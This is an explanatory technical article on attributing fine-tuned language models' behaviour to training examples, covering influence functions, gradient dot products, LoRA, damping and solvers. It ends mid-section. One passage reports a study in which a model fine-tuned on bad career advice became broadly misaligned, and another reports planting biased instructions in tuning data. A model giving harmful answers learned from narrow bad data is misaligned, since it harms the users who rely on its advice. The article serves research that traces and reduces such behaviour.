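# Influence-function approximations for attributing fine-tuned models to their training data, and how they relate to gradient methods

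## What attribution asks of a fine-tuned model

Training data attribution scores each of a model's training examples by how much it affects a given output of the trained model. That output is called the query, and it is usually a prompt together with the completion to be explained. An example's score for a query is its attribution score. Much of this work on language models concerns fine-tuning, which is further training, often on a few thousand examples, that adapts a general pre-trained model to a task or a way of answering. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model has the examples on disk and can act on the scores, for instance by deleting some examples and training again.

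Many of the methods that scale to large models compare gradients, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues explain in *dattri-LLM* (2026). These methods multiply the gradient of the query's loss by the gradient of each training example's loss, either directly or after transforming them. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, transform the gradients using the curvature of the training loss, which is how quickly the loss's slope changes as the parameters change. Curvature takes a lot of compute to calculate for a network with billions of parameters, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth the extra compute.

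### Why trace an answer to its fine-tuning data

Finding bad labels is the easiest use to test, because an experimenter can plant the errors. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) takes five two-class text datasets, flips the label on a random 20% of the training examples, fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on the result and uses AUC to measure how well influence scores separate flipped examples from clean ones. AUC is the probability that a random flipped example ranks as more harmful than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another approach scores each example by its influence on itself, so it needs no separate query. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), mislabelled examples often have high self-influence because the model has to adjust to fit them, whereas the rest of the data already support the clean ones. A human reviewer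 can then check the highest-scoring examples first. How well influence scores find bad labels depends on the data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified handwritten digit all had flipped labels, but for a misclassified chest X-ray only three of the ten did.

Developers also use attribution to select the training examples that help on a target task. Liu and colleagues' library can do this during training. It scores each example in the current batch against a target gradient and removes the contributions of low-scoring examples before the model updates.

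For AI safety, the most interesting use of attribution is explaining unintended behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and a second model classified about 45% of its answers as misaligned. Retraining without a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores instead lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

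These effects are modest, and the model still misbehaves in two answers out of five. But every example in the set was bad advice, so a filter that only separates good advice from bad would have flagged them all and given no basis for choosing which to remove. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the examples that WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, rated most harmful, misalignment did not change significantly. The scores therefore reflected a difference between examples that the classifier's ratings did not capture.

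*f-INE* (2025) instead introduces the cause itself, by adding biased instructions about Joe Biden or abortion to an instruction-tuning dataset. It then fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture and scores every training example by its influence on the sentiment the model expresses about the subject.

### Losses and per-example gradients

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss on an example z, with prompt x and completion tokens y₁ to y_T, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the completion's actual tokens:

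ℓ(z; θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gives it probability 0.05. A low loss on a completion therefore means that the model gives the completion a high probability. Attribution measures a training example's effect on an answer by its effect on the loss of that answer.

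The gradient of the loss has one entry per trainable parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, using a gradient averaged over a batch of examples. Attribution needs the gradient of a single example's loss, called the per-example gradient, which ordinary training does not need to keep.

Per-example gradients are large. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. As Liu and colleagues write it out, one example's gradient for W is a sum over token positions,

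∂ℓ/∂W = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

where aₜ is the layer's input at position t and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the result holds 16.8 million numbers, for one layer and one example. Software can store the vectors aₜ and gₜ instead, at 8,192 numbers per token, and rebuild the matrix exactly when needed. That saves space for examples shorter than 2,048 tokens. Over a whole model of 7 billion parameters, a single example's gradient has 7 billion entries, or 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. A full set for 5,900 training examples would take up about 83 terabytes.

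### Low-rank adaptation

Few people who fine-tune a large model on a budget train all of its parameters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W0 and trains a small correction to it:

W = W0 + s·BA

If W0 is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64. Hu and colleagues set the constant factor s to α/r, with α fixed, so that changing the rank does not require a new search for the learning rate. They start A at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero at first and the model begins fine-tuning with exactly its pre-trained behaviour.

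At rank r, low-rank adaptation trains r(d + k) parameters for a d × k matrix instead of dk. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width and uses rank 8. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer then has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained parameters, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The reduction shrinks in proportion as the rank rises, so at rank 32, which Paulo and colleagues used, the factor for such a layer is 64. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of 10,000. This reduction is larger because GPT-3's layers are wider, the rank was 4, and they adapted only two of the matrices in each attention block.

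LoRA also narrows what attribution has to explain, because W0 stays fixed and the fine-tuning examples change the model only through A and B. Gradients with respect to A and B are therefore enough to describe the examples' effect. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for attribution, notes that storing only these gradients cuts the storage per example by orders of magnitude. If every layer shrank by a factor of 256, the 83 terabytes above would fall to about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

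### Leaving one example out

Underneath all of this is a counterfactual question: what would the model have done if this example had been absent? The literal way to answer is leave-one-out retraining. Train on the full set S, train again on S without the example zᵢ, and compare the loss on the query z′:

LOOᵢ = ℓ(z′; θ(S without zᵢ)) − ℓ(z′; θ(S))

where θ(S) means the parameters that result from training on S. If the loss on the query goes up when zᵢ is missing, then zᵢ was helping.

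Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions into modern machine learning to avoid retraining, which they call "prohibitively slow". They checked their approximation against retraining for only 500 selected training points in a logistic regression and 100 in a convolutional neural network, both classifiers of handwritten digits. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, judge that retraining takes too much compute "even for small models".

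For the career-advice model, leaving out each of 5,900 examples in turn means 5,900 more fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, though the retrained models can then serve any number of queries. Randomness in training multiplies the number of runs needed. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filtered dataset, varying the random initialisation and the order of the data, even though they were removing large fractions of the dataset. Removing one example presumably changes the loss far less than removing a fifth of the data, so it would need at least as much averaging. At 12 runs per example, the total is 70,800 runs.

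The Shapley value is an even more thorough measure, because it averages an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the training data. Quirke and colleagues point out that computing it exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples, which is more than a million runs for twenty examples.

### The linear datamodeling score

Measuring the true effect of every training example takes too much compute, so *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing approximate scores by removing many examples at once. Nearly all attribution methods are additive, meaning they treat the effect of a group of examples as the sum of the effects of its members. Adding up the scores of the examples in any subset therefore predicts how a model trained on that subset would behave. The test, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), checks these predictions against models that have actually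 been retrained.

The procedure draws m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, and trains one model on each. For a query z′ and attribution scores τᵢ,

LDS = ρ( [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)], [τ(S₁), …, τ(Sₘ)] )

where f(Sⱼ) is the output of the model trained on Sⱼ, τ(Sⱼ) is the sum of τᵢ over the examples in Sⱼ, and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps. With scores that count helpful examples as positive, f has to be a quantity that rises when the model does better on the query, so f(Sⱼ) is taken here as minus the query's loss. The LDS of a method is the average over many queries.

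Suppose the training set has four examples, and an attribution method scores them +4, +1, 0 and −2 for a query. Someone trains four models, each on two of the examples, and measures each model's loss on the query.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Query loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
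| 3 and 4 | −2 | 4 | 2.1 | 4 |

Rank 1 is the best model for the query, meaning the one with the lowest loss. The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the middle two. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 2. Since there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6·2/(4·(4² − 1)) = 0.8. The scores range from −2 to 4 and the losses from 1.2 to 2.1, but this difference in scale doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on order.

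An LDS of 0.8 would be impressive on a real model, but it means very little when it comes from four subsets, since a random ordering scores 0.8 or better one time in six. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models, and Quirke and colleagues used 400 copies of the small language model GPT-2. Experimenters use fewer for larger models. For example, *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) follows an existing benchmark in using 64 subsets, each holding half the data, for an image generator fine-tuned with LoRA.

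A few hundred training runs are enough to evaluate an attribution method. One can instead fit the scores directly to the outputs of retrained models. These scores, known as datamodels, do very well on this test, but Park and colleagues estimate that an accurate fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of runs.

### Which way the sign points

From here on, a positive score means that training on the example lowers the query's loss, as in the leave-one-out difference above. Papers and software libraries do not all use this convention, so anyone who moves between them has to check the sign.

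Koh and Liang define influence as the change in test loss when an example gains weight, so helpful examples have negative scores. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) use the same convention in *DataInf*, a method for LoRA-tuned models, and *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* also treats the highest positive scores as harmful. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) uses the opposite sign, so mislabelled examples should score lower than correct ones. Park and colleagues omit the minus sign in Koh and Liang's influence formula. If the output is the loss itself, good scores from Park and colleagues' formula will correlate negatively with it, and an LDS calculation that ignores this sign difference will make a good method look terrible.

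Scoring a training example against itself is a quick way to check the sign of the scores. Giving an example more weight should lower its own loss, so its self-score should be positive under the convention used here. If it is negative, the sign of every score should be flipped.

### Four positions on curvature

Researchers who agree on all of the above still disagree about how to handle curvature. Some want to approximate it as closely as they can. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found in a controlled classification experiment that better approximations of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, consistently gave better influence scores. Others, including Kwon and colleagues, prefer a rough approximation that takes less computation in a small space, arguing that it does less harm when each layer has as few trainable parameters as LoRA leaves it. Still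 others leave curvature out and compare the gradients as they are, which *Under the Influence* (2026) admits sounds naive but suggests may be better than it looks. Some researchers distrust influence scores for language models however they are computed. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which large influence scores accompanied negligible changes in model behavior. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, toxicity and bias filtering, and fact tracing, found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines without attribution were enough for some tasks.

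## How gradient dot products and influence functions follow from one formula

A gradient dot product and an influence function both estimate how the trained parameters would move if one training example counted for slightly less, and how much that movement would raise the query's loss. The dot product treats the training loss as linear around those parameters, while the influence function also accounts for its curvature.

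### The classical derivation

Koh and Liang start from the average loss over the n training examples,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

and assume that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise it. They then give one example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves to new parameters θ̂(ε), which minimise R(θ) + ε·ℓ(z; θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the weight the example already had, which amounts to deleting it. Anyone who knows how θ̂(ε) responds to ε can therefore predict the result of leave-one-out retraining without doing it.

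At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε·∇ℓ(z; θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side has a derivative of zero with respect to ε. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

H·(dθ̂/dε) + g = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹g

where H is the Hessian of R and g is the gradient of the example's loss. The last step is the chain rule. If q is the gradient of the query's loss, then that loss changes at the rate

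dℓ(z′)/dε = q·(dθ̂/dε) = −q·H⁻¹g

Under the convention that helpful examples have positive scores, the score is q·H⁻¹g, without the minus sign. Deleting the example should raise the query's loss by about this score divided by n.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. If we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with loss ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. For the point 10, g = 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that deleting it changes θ by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The prediction is off because deleting one point in five is not a small change. In this model the true change is always n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, so with 5,900 data points the two would differ by less than 0.02%.

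The inverse Hessian describes what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. The Hessian H is large in directions where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on those examples, so a single example cannot move the parameters far in those directions. It can have a large effect in directions that the other examples barely constrain.

Koh and Liang show the effect of omitting H⁻¹ in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Each image's gradient in this model is its list of pixel values times a number whose sign depends on the label. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images with the same label can't be negative either. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 therefore counts as helpful for a test 7, and every training 1 as harmful. Under the full influence score, which closely matched retraining in their test on a similar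 model, many of the 7s count as harmful. However, logistic regression on raw pixels is an especially bad case for the dot product, and gradients in a deep network are not confined to one sign in this way.

### What the assumptions ask of a network

The derivation needs the average loss to be twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum and H has an inverse. It also needs training to have reached that minimum. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) starts from the same convexity assumption. Regularised logistic regression satisfies these conditions, but neural networks generally don't.

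LoRA violates the requirement of a single minimum because the model depends on the trained matrices B and A only through their product BA. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves that product unchanged, so unless weight decay favours one version over another, every minimum belongs to a family of equally good ones. The eigenvalues of the Hessian H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. The curvature along such a family is zero, so H has zero eigenvalues and therefore no inverse. These flat directions do little harm, because no example's loss changes along them and so no gradient points along them. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the Hessian of an over-parameterised network has many zero or near-zero eigenvalues, and these may do more harm.

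Negative eigenvalues cause more trouble. They mean the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the parameters are not at a minimum. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, ran into this while scoring training examples for LoRA-tuned models that take both images and text. They tried to apply the inverse of the raw Hessian with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that assumes all eigenvalues are positive. The largest influence score was 0.19 after 10 iterations, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten highest-ranked training examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160.

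Koh and Liang's remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. They needed it for their retraining check, which used a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian had non-positive eigenvalues. With λ = 0.01, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes for the most influential examples. To measure the changes, they removed each example and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. The test therefore measured how the finished model would respond to more training, and a more recent derivation starts from that question.

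### A derivation from the final model alone

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who has the training data and the final model but no record of the training process, as often happens with a model downloaded from the internet. They can't measure what an example contributed during training, but they can still ask how sensitive the final model is to it, meaning how much the result of a little further training would depend on whether the example was included.

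Let Δ be the change in parameters that this further training produces. If Δ is small, a Taylor expansion describes the training loss near the current parameters θ, and further training approximately chooses the Δ that minimises

R(θ) + ∇R·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first three terms are the expansion, and the fourth penalizes large Δ. Wei and colleagues include the penalty to keep Δ in the region where the expansion is accurate and to ensure that the expression has a minimum. None of this requires R to be convex or ∇R to be zero.

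Now leave out the Hessian term. What remains is a slope plus a penalty, and its minimum is at Δ = −∇R/λ. If the example's weight falls by ε, the gradient of the training loss becomes ∇R − εg, and the minimum moves to −(∇R − εg)/λ. The difference between these two is εg/λ. To first order, the query's loss changes by q times this difference, so the score per unit of weight is

q·g/λ

This is the gradient dot product. The penalty λ divides every score by the same number and has no effect on the ranking.

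With the Hessian term kept, the minimum satisfies (H + λI)Δ = −∇R. Lowering the example's weight by ε and differentiating, as in the classical derivation, gives the score

q·(H + λI)⁻¹(g + HᵢΔ₀)

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the example's own loss and Δ₀ is the change that further training on the full dataset would produce. If training has converged, then ∇R and Δ₀ are both zero, and the result is the damped influence function q·(H + λI)⁻¹g. (Wei and colleagues write R as a sum over examples instead of an average, which rescales H and λ by n.)

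The two scores therefore differ in one term of the same expansion. Equivalently, the dot product is an influence function in which every direction has the same curvature. *Under the Influence* describes gradient similarity this way, as replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix.

*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) also derives both the gradient dot product and the influence function, by considering one more training step on the example. A step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the query's loss by about η·q·g, a quantity that TracIn adds up over saved checkpoints. A step of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, lowers it by about q·H⁻¹g. The learning rate therefore corresponds to 1/λ. Guu and colleagues also point out that most fine-tuning of language models uses optimisers such as Adam, whose updates differ greatly in size from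 those of plain gradient descent. In those cases, the model's actual training would not have taken either step.

Grad-Cos, which scales both gradients to length one, does not follow from this expansion, and Wei and colleagues say that their theory does not support the scaling. Its ranking can instead be derived from RelatIF, a variant of influence functions. RelatIF divides each score by the size of the parameter change that the example causes, so that unusual examples with huge gradients do not rank first for every query. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows that when λ is much larger than the curvature, RelatIF reduces to q·g divided by the length of g. For a fixed query, this ranks training examples exactly as Grad-Cos does.

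### When training has not converged

Developers often stop fine-tuning after a few passes through the data, well before the gradient of the training loss reaches zero. The term HᵢΔ₀ then does not vanish. Wei and colleagues show that g + HᵢΔ₀ is approximately the gradient the example would have after further training on the full dataset. If the model still fits an example badly but one more pass over the data would fix that, the example's present gradient is large and its later gradient is close to zero. The standard influence function uses the present gradient, so it overstates how much the example matters to the model that further training would produce.

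Koh and Liang drop the term, arguing that it is small near a minimum. They split a Newton step from parameters that have not quite converged into two parts. The first follows the remaining gradient over the whole dataset and is the same whichever example gains weight, so it can't affect the ranking. The second is the usual influence. They ignore the product of ε and the remaining gradient, which is harder to justify the less converged the model is. Wei and colleagues also leave the term out of their main experiments, to match existing methods, so those experiments don't show whether including it would improve the scores.

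The Hessian is awkward here for another reason. For the penalised expansion to have a minimum, λ must be greater than the size of the most negative eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is −3, for instance, λ has to exceed 3, and this much damping affects all the other directions as well. The usual way out, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix and then add damping. For a network with a single output f, the second derivative of the loss is

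ℓ″·∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′·∇²f

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to f. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first part and drops the second, which contains the second derivatives of the network itself. Since common losses are convex in the output, ℓ″ is never negative, and neither are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Any positive λ then makes it invertible.

The correction for unfinished training also simplifies to multiplying each example's score by a single number. The standard score uses the gradient g = ℓ′·∇f. The corrected score replaces ℓ′ with ℓ′ + ℓ″·(∇f·Δ₀), the slope of the loss after the output has moved as further training would move it. This multiplier differs between examples, so the correction can change their ranking.

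### How damping moves between the two scores

The effect of λ is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of H. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the eigenvalues, and let qₖ and gₖ be the components of the two gradients along eigenvector k. The influence score is then

Σₖ qₖgₖ/(hₖ + λ)

The gradient dot product is the same sum without the denominators. Influence functions give the most weight to flat directions, where h is small, and the least to steep ones. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that when the Gauss-Newton matrix is used as the curvature, the steep directions are those in which a small change in parameters would strongly alter the model's predictions on the data used to compute the matrix.

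Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. Training example 1 has the gradient (2, 0), training example 2 has (0, 1), and the query has (1, 1). The dot products with the query gradient are 2 and 1, so example 1 ranks first. With damping λ, the influence scores are 2/(2 + λ) and 1/(0.5 + λ).

| λ | Score of example 1 | Score of example 2 | Ratio of the scores |
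|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.095 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.0196 | 0.0100 | 1.97 |

With little damping, example 2 ranks first because its gradient points in a direction where the training loss has lower curvature. The two examples tie at λ = 1. By λ = 10, example 1 ranks first, as it does by dot product, and as λ grows further, the ratio of the scores approaches 2, the ratio of the dot products. Both scores shrink towards zero, but shrinking them by the same factor doesn't change their ranking.

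Whether a given λ counts as large depends on the eigenvalues, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* sets λ to a multiple of the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. If no eigenvalue is negative and the multiple is 0.1, a flat direction gets 11 times the weight of the most curved one. If the multiple is 10, it gets only 1.1 times as much, and the result is nearly proportional to a gradient dot product. A λ of 0.01 could have either effect, depending on the model and on how the software scales the loss. A comparison between influence functions and dot products is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the damping relative to the curvature.

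*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) interprets damping as a soft filter. Damping multiplies the weight 1/h of a direction with curvature h by h/(h + λ), which is close to 1 when h is well above λ and close to 0 when h is well below it. This limits the contribution of the flattest directions, whose undamped weights would be very large and whose estimated curvature is often mostly noise.

### Damping as a limit on training steps

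Damping can also be interpreted as a limit on training time. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) observes that a penalty on distance from the trained parameters acts much like stopping gradient descent early, at least for a quadratic loss. Damped influence then roughly describes how the model would respond to a change in the data if it were trained for a limited number of further steps.

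*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives a formula that makes the connection exact for a quadratic loss. It follows how the parameters respond to a change in one example's weight over T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. Along a direction with curvature h and damping λ, the response to the example's gradient has the weight

(1 − (1 − η(h + λ))^T)/(h + λ)

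After one step, this weight equals η in every direction, which gives the gradient dot product. If η is small enough for the steps to be stable, the bracketed power shrinks to zero as T grows, and the weight tends to 1/(h + λ), which gives the damped influence function.

In the two-parameter example with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, one step gives example 1 a score of 0.4 and example 2 a score of 0.2, the same 2-to-1 ratio as the dot products. Example 1 still leads narrowly after seven steps, by 0.794 to 0.790, but after eight steps example 2 leads by 0.832 to 0.797. The scores approach 0.8 and 1.0 respectively. Example 1's score levels off much sooner because it depends on the steep direction, where training converges faster than in the flat one.

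This suggests that neither score is better in general, since they predict the effects of different amounts of training. Wei and colleagues compared the scores with actual further training, and their results broadly fit this pattern. They suggest using λ to interpolate between the two scores. For two of the influence methods they ran, λ = 0.01 matched further training better than the 0.001 used in earlier work, and the match kept improving as λ rose. They did not search for the best value.

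### A curvature matrix that changed almost nothing

An influence function can also turn into a dot product without anyone choosing a large λ. Having given up on the raw Hessian, Yao and colleagues tried the empirical Fisher, a common stand-in for it that averages the outer products of per-example gradients:

F = (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The matrix F was built from the gradients of m = 32 training examples, for a part of the model with about 6×10⁸ parameters, so it has at most 32 non-zero eigenvalues. In every direction perpendicular to those gradients, F is zero and the damped inverse (F + λI)⁻¹ only divides by λ. It therefore weights all these directions equally, as the dot product does.

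Yao and colleagues measured the effect by taking the cosine between the query's gradient before and after multiplication by the damped inverse. A value of 1 would mean that the curvature had changed only the gradient's length. They got 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees. Doubling the number of examples raised the captured share of the gradient by a factor of only about 1.3, because the 32 gradients were nearly perpendicular to each other, with an average cosine of −0.002. They did not share a small set of directions that a few examples could capture.

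The usual numerical checks showed no problem. The solver's relative error was about 10⁻⁶, and the small matrix it had to invert was well conditioned. Rankings based on separate sets of 32 examples had a correlation of 0.993, but if F hardly matters, both rankings are close to the dot-product ranking and will agree whatever the curvature is. The cosine check takes one line of code once the damped inverse is available, and seems worth running before spending compute on curvature for a new model.

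Even with an angle of 9 degrees, some examples can change rank. The gradients of the 32 examples used to estimate the Fisher lie in the directions it shrinks, so those examples' scores can change considerably. An example whose gradient barely overlaps with those 32 keeps almost exactly its dot-product score. If the Fisher included every training example, every training gradient would lie within the directions it covers, and the curvature would affect every score. The problem here came from estimating curvature with a small sample, so it is little evidence about whether curvature itself is useful. Yao and colleagues then used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored curvature (EK-FAC), which approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix layer by layer from the statistics of each layer's inputs and output gradients. This approach does not confine curvature to the span of a few examples.

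## The case for approximating curvature as closely as possible

The influence scores Yao and colleagues computed with their first usable curvature matrix were effectively gradient dot products. Researchers who want a close approximation of curvature suspect that a poor inverse also explains many bad results in the literature. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that influence functions have sometimes done worse than plain dot products in public comparisons that used LiSSA, the solver Koh and Liang adopted. LiSSA approaches the answer in small steps, so stopping it early or picking a bad step size gives an inaccurate answer. On this view, such comparisons are weak evidence against using curvature, and scores should improve as the inverse becomes more accurate.

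Computing influence scores requires solving (H + λI)u = q for the vector u. Each training example's score is then u·g, so each query needs only one solution, regardless of the number of examples. H is too large to write out for a model with 7 billion parameters, where it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even one rank-8 LoRA layer with 65,536 trained parameters has a Hessian with 4.3 billion entries. Iterative solvers avoid writing out H by computing only its products with vectors. Structured approximations replace H with a matrix that is easy to invert.

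### What the inverse removes from a gradient

In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) ran a small test of the benefit of including curvature. They took ten factual sentences, such as one about who painted the Mona Lisa, and a paraphrase of each. Using OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, they computed the similarity of every pair among the 20 sentences, once from the two gradients alone and once with the inverse curvature between them. They normalised both measures so that every sentence had similarity 1 with itself.

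When compared by gradients alone, unrelated sentences mostly looked more alike than a sentence and its paraphrase, but with curvature included, the paraphrases were consistently more similar. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the directions of highest curvature correspond to general features of language, such as sentence structure, which push the gradients of almost any two sentences the same way. Applying the inverse curvature shrinks these shared directions and leaves the more specific ones. They compare this to TF-IDF, a search-engine formula that gives common words little weight, and show that for a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, influence functions amount to a form of TF-IDF.

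This is a plausible account of what a dot product gets wrong, but the test used only ten pairs of sentences. It also involved no retraining, and similarity of meaning is not the same as an effect on the model.

### Iterative solvers

LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm, rests on the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which converges when a is between 0 and 2. The same series works for a matrix whose eigenvalues lie in that range, and multiplying by a small η brings them into it. Adding the terms one at a time gives the recursion

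uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η[(H̃ₜ + λI)uₜ₋₁ − q]

where H̃ₜ is an estimate of the curvature from a fresh random batch of training data. The bracket is the amount by which the current guess fails to solve the equation. Each step is therefore stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic ½u·(H + λI)u − u·q, whose minimum is the solution. Public implementations usually start from u₀ = q, so before the first step the score is exactly the gradient dot product.

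Each step needs only the product of H and u, not H itself. Klochkov and Liu use the Gauss-Newton matrix for H and approximate this product by running the model with its parameters shifted slightly along u, then slightly in the opposite direction. They use the difference between the two outputs to estimate how the outputs change as the parameters move along u. They then multiply this estimate by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs and backpropagate the result. This takes three forward passes and one backward pass per batch.

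Conjugate gradients, the solver Yao and colleagues tried on the raw Hessian, minimises the same quadratic. It chooses each search direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress, and it calculates the length of each step, so there is no learning rate to tune. Both calculations assume that the matrix stays the same from step to step. Random batches change the matrix, while computing an exact matrix-vector product takes a pass over the whole dataset at every step. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, this is why researchers usually prefer LiSSA for attribution.

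LiSSA has a bad reputation too, mostly because its users have had to guess the step size, the batch size and the number of steps. Klochkov and Liu derive all three from two properties of the Gauss-Newton matrix, its largest eigenvalue h_max and its trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues:

- step size η = 1/(h_max + λ)
- batch size of at least C·trace/h_max, with C around 2
- number of steps about 2/(ηλ)

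The batch rule is new. The loss on a single batch can curve much more steeply in some direction than the loss on the whole dataset, so a step size that is safe on average can overshoot on that batch. The average over many runs still converges to the right answer, but an individual run may not. For language models, the rule assumes that the gradients of different tokens in a sequence are mostly uncorrelated.

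Both properties can be estimated from products with random vectors. With λ = 5, Klochkov and Liu get the following settings.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
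| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

One ordinary text sequence per batch is enough for all three language models, and the code handles 7-billion-parameter models on a single machine with four A100 GPUs. However, each query requires repeating the whole procedure.

At λ = 5, the damping Klochkov and Liu chose for demonstration, LiSSA accurately solves a heavily damped problem. Dividing λ by 100 would multiply the number of steps by about 100. The eigenvalues of Llama-1's matrix sum to about 40,000, so at most 8,000 of its 7 billion directions can have a curvature h above 5. In all the others, the weight 1/(h + λ) lies between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the equal weighting of a dot product. The few steep directions may still hold much of the gradient, and the paraphrase test, which also used λ = 5, suggests that reducing their weight makes a difference.

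Klochkov and Liu checked the scores only on image classifiers. For 25 training images and 500 test images, they compared LiSSA with the proximal Bregman response function, a form of continued training approximated by damped influence functions. For some training images the two agreed closely, and for others both were too small to distinguish from zero. For a third group both were large but disagreed, perhaps because the continued training had moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. They also confirmed the batch rule on ResNet-18. Scores from batches of 100 or 200 converged sooner than the average of ten runs with batches of 10, even though those ten runs together used as much data as the run with batches of 100.

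### From the Hessian to EK-FAC

Structured approximations start by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a classifier or a language model with many outputs, the Hessian splits into two parts, H = G + R, with

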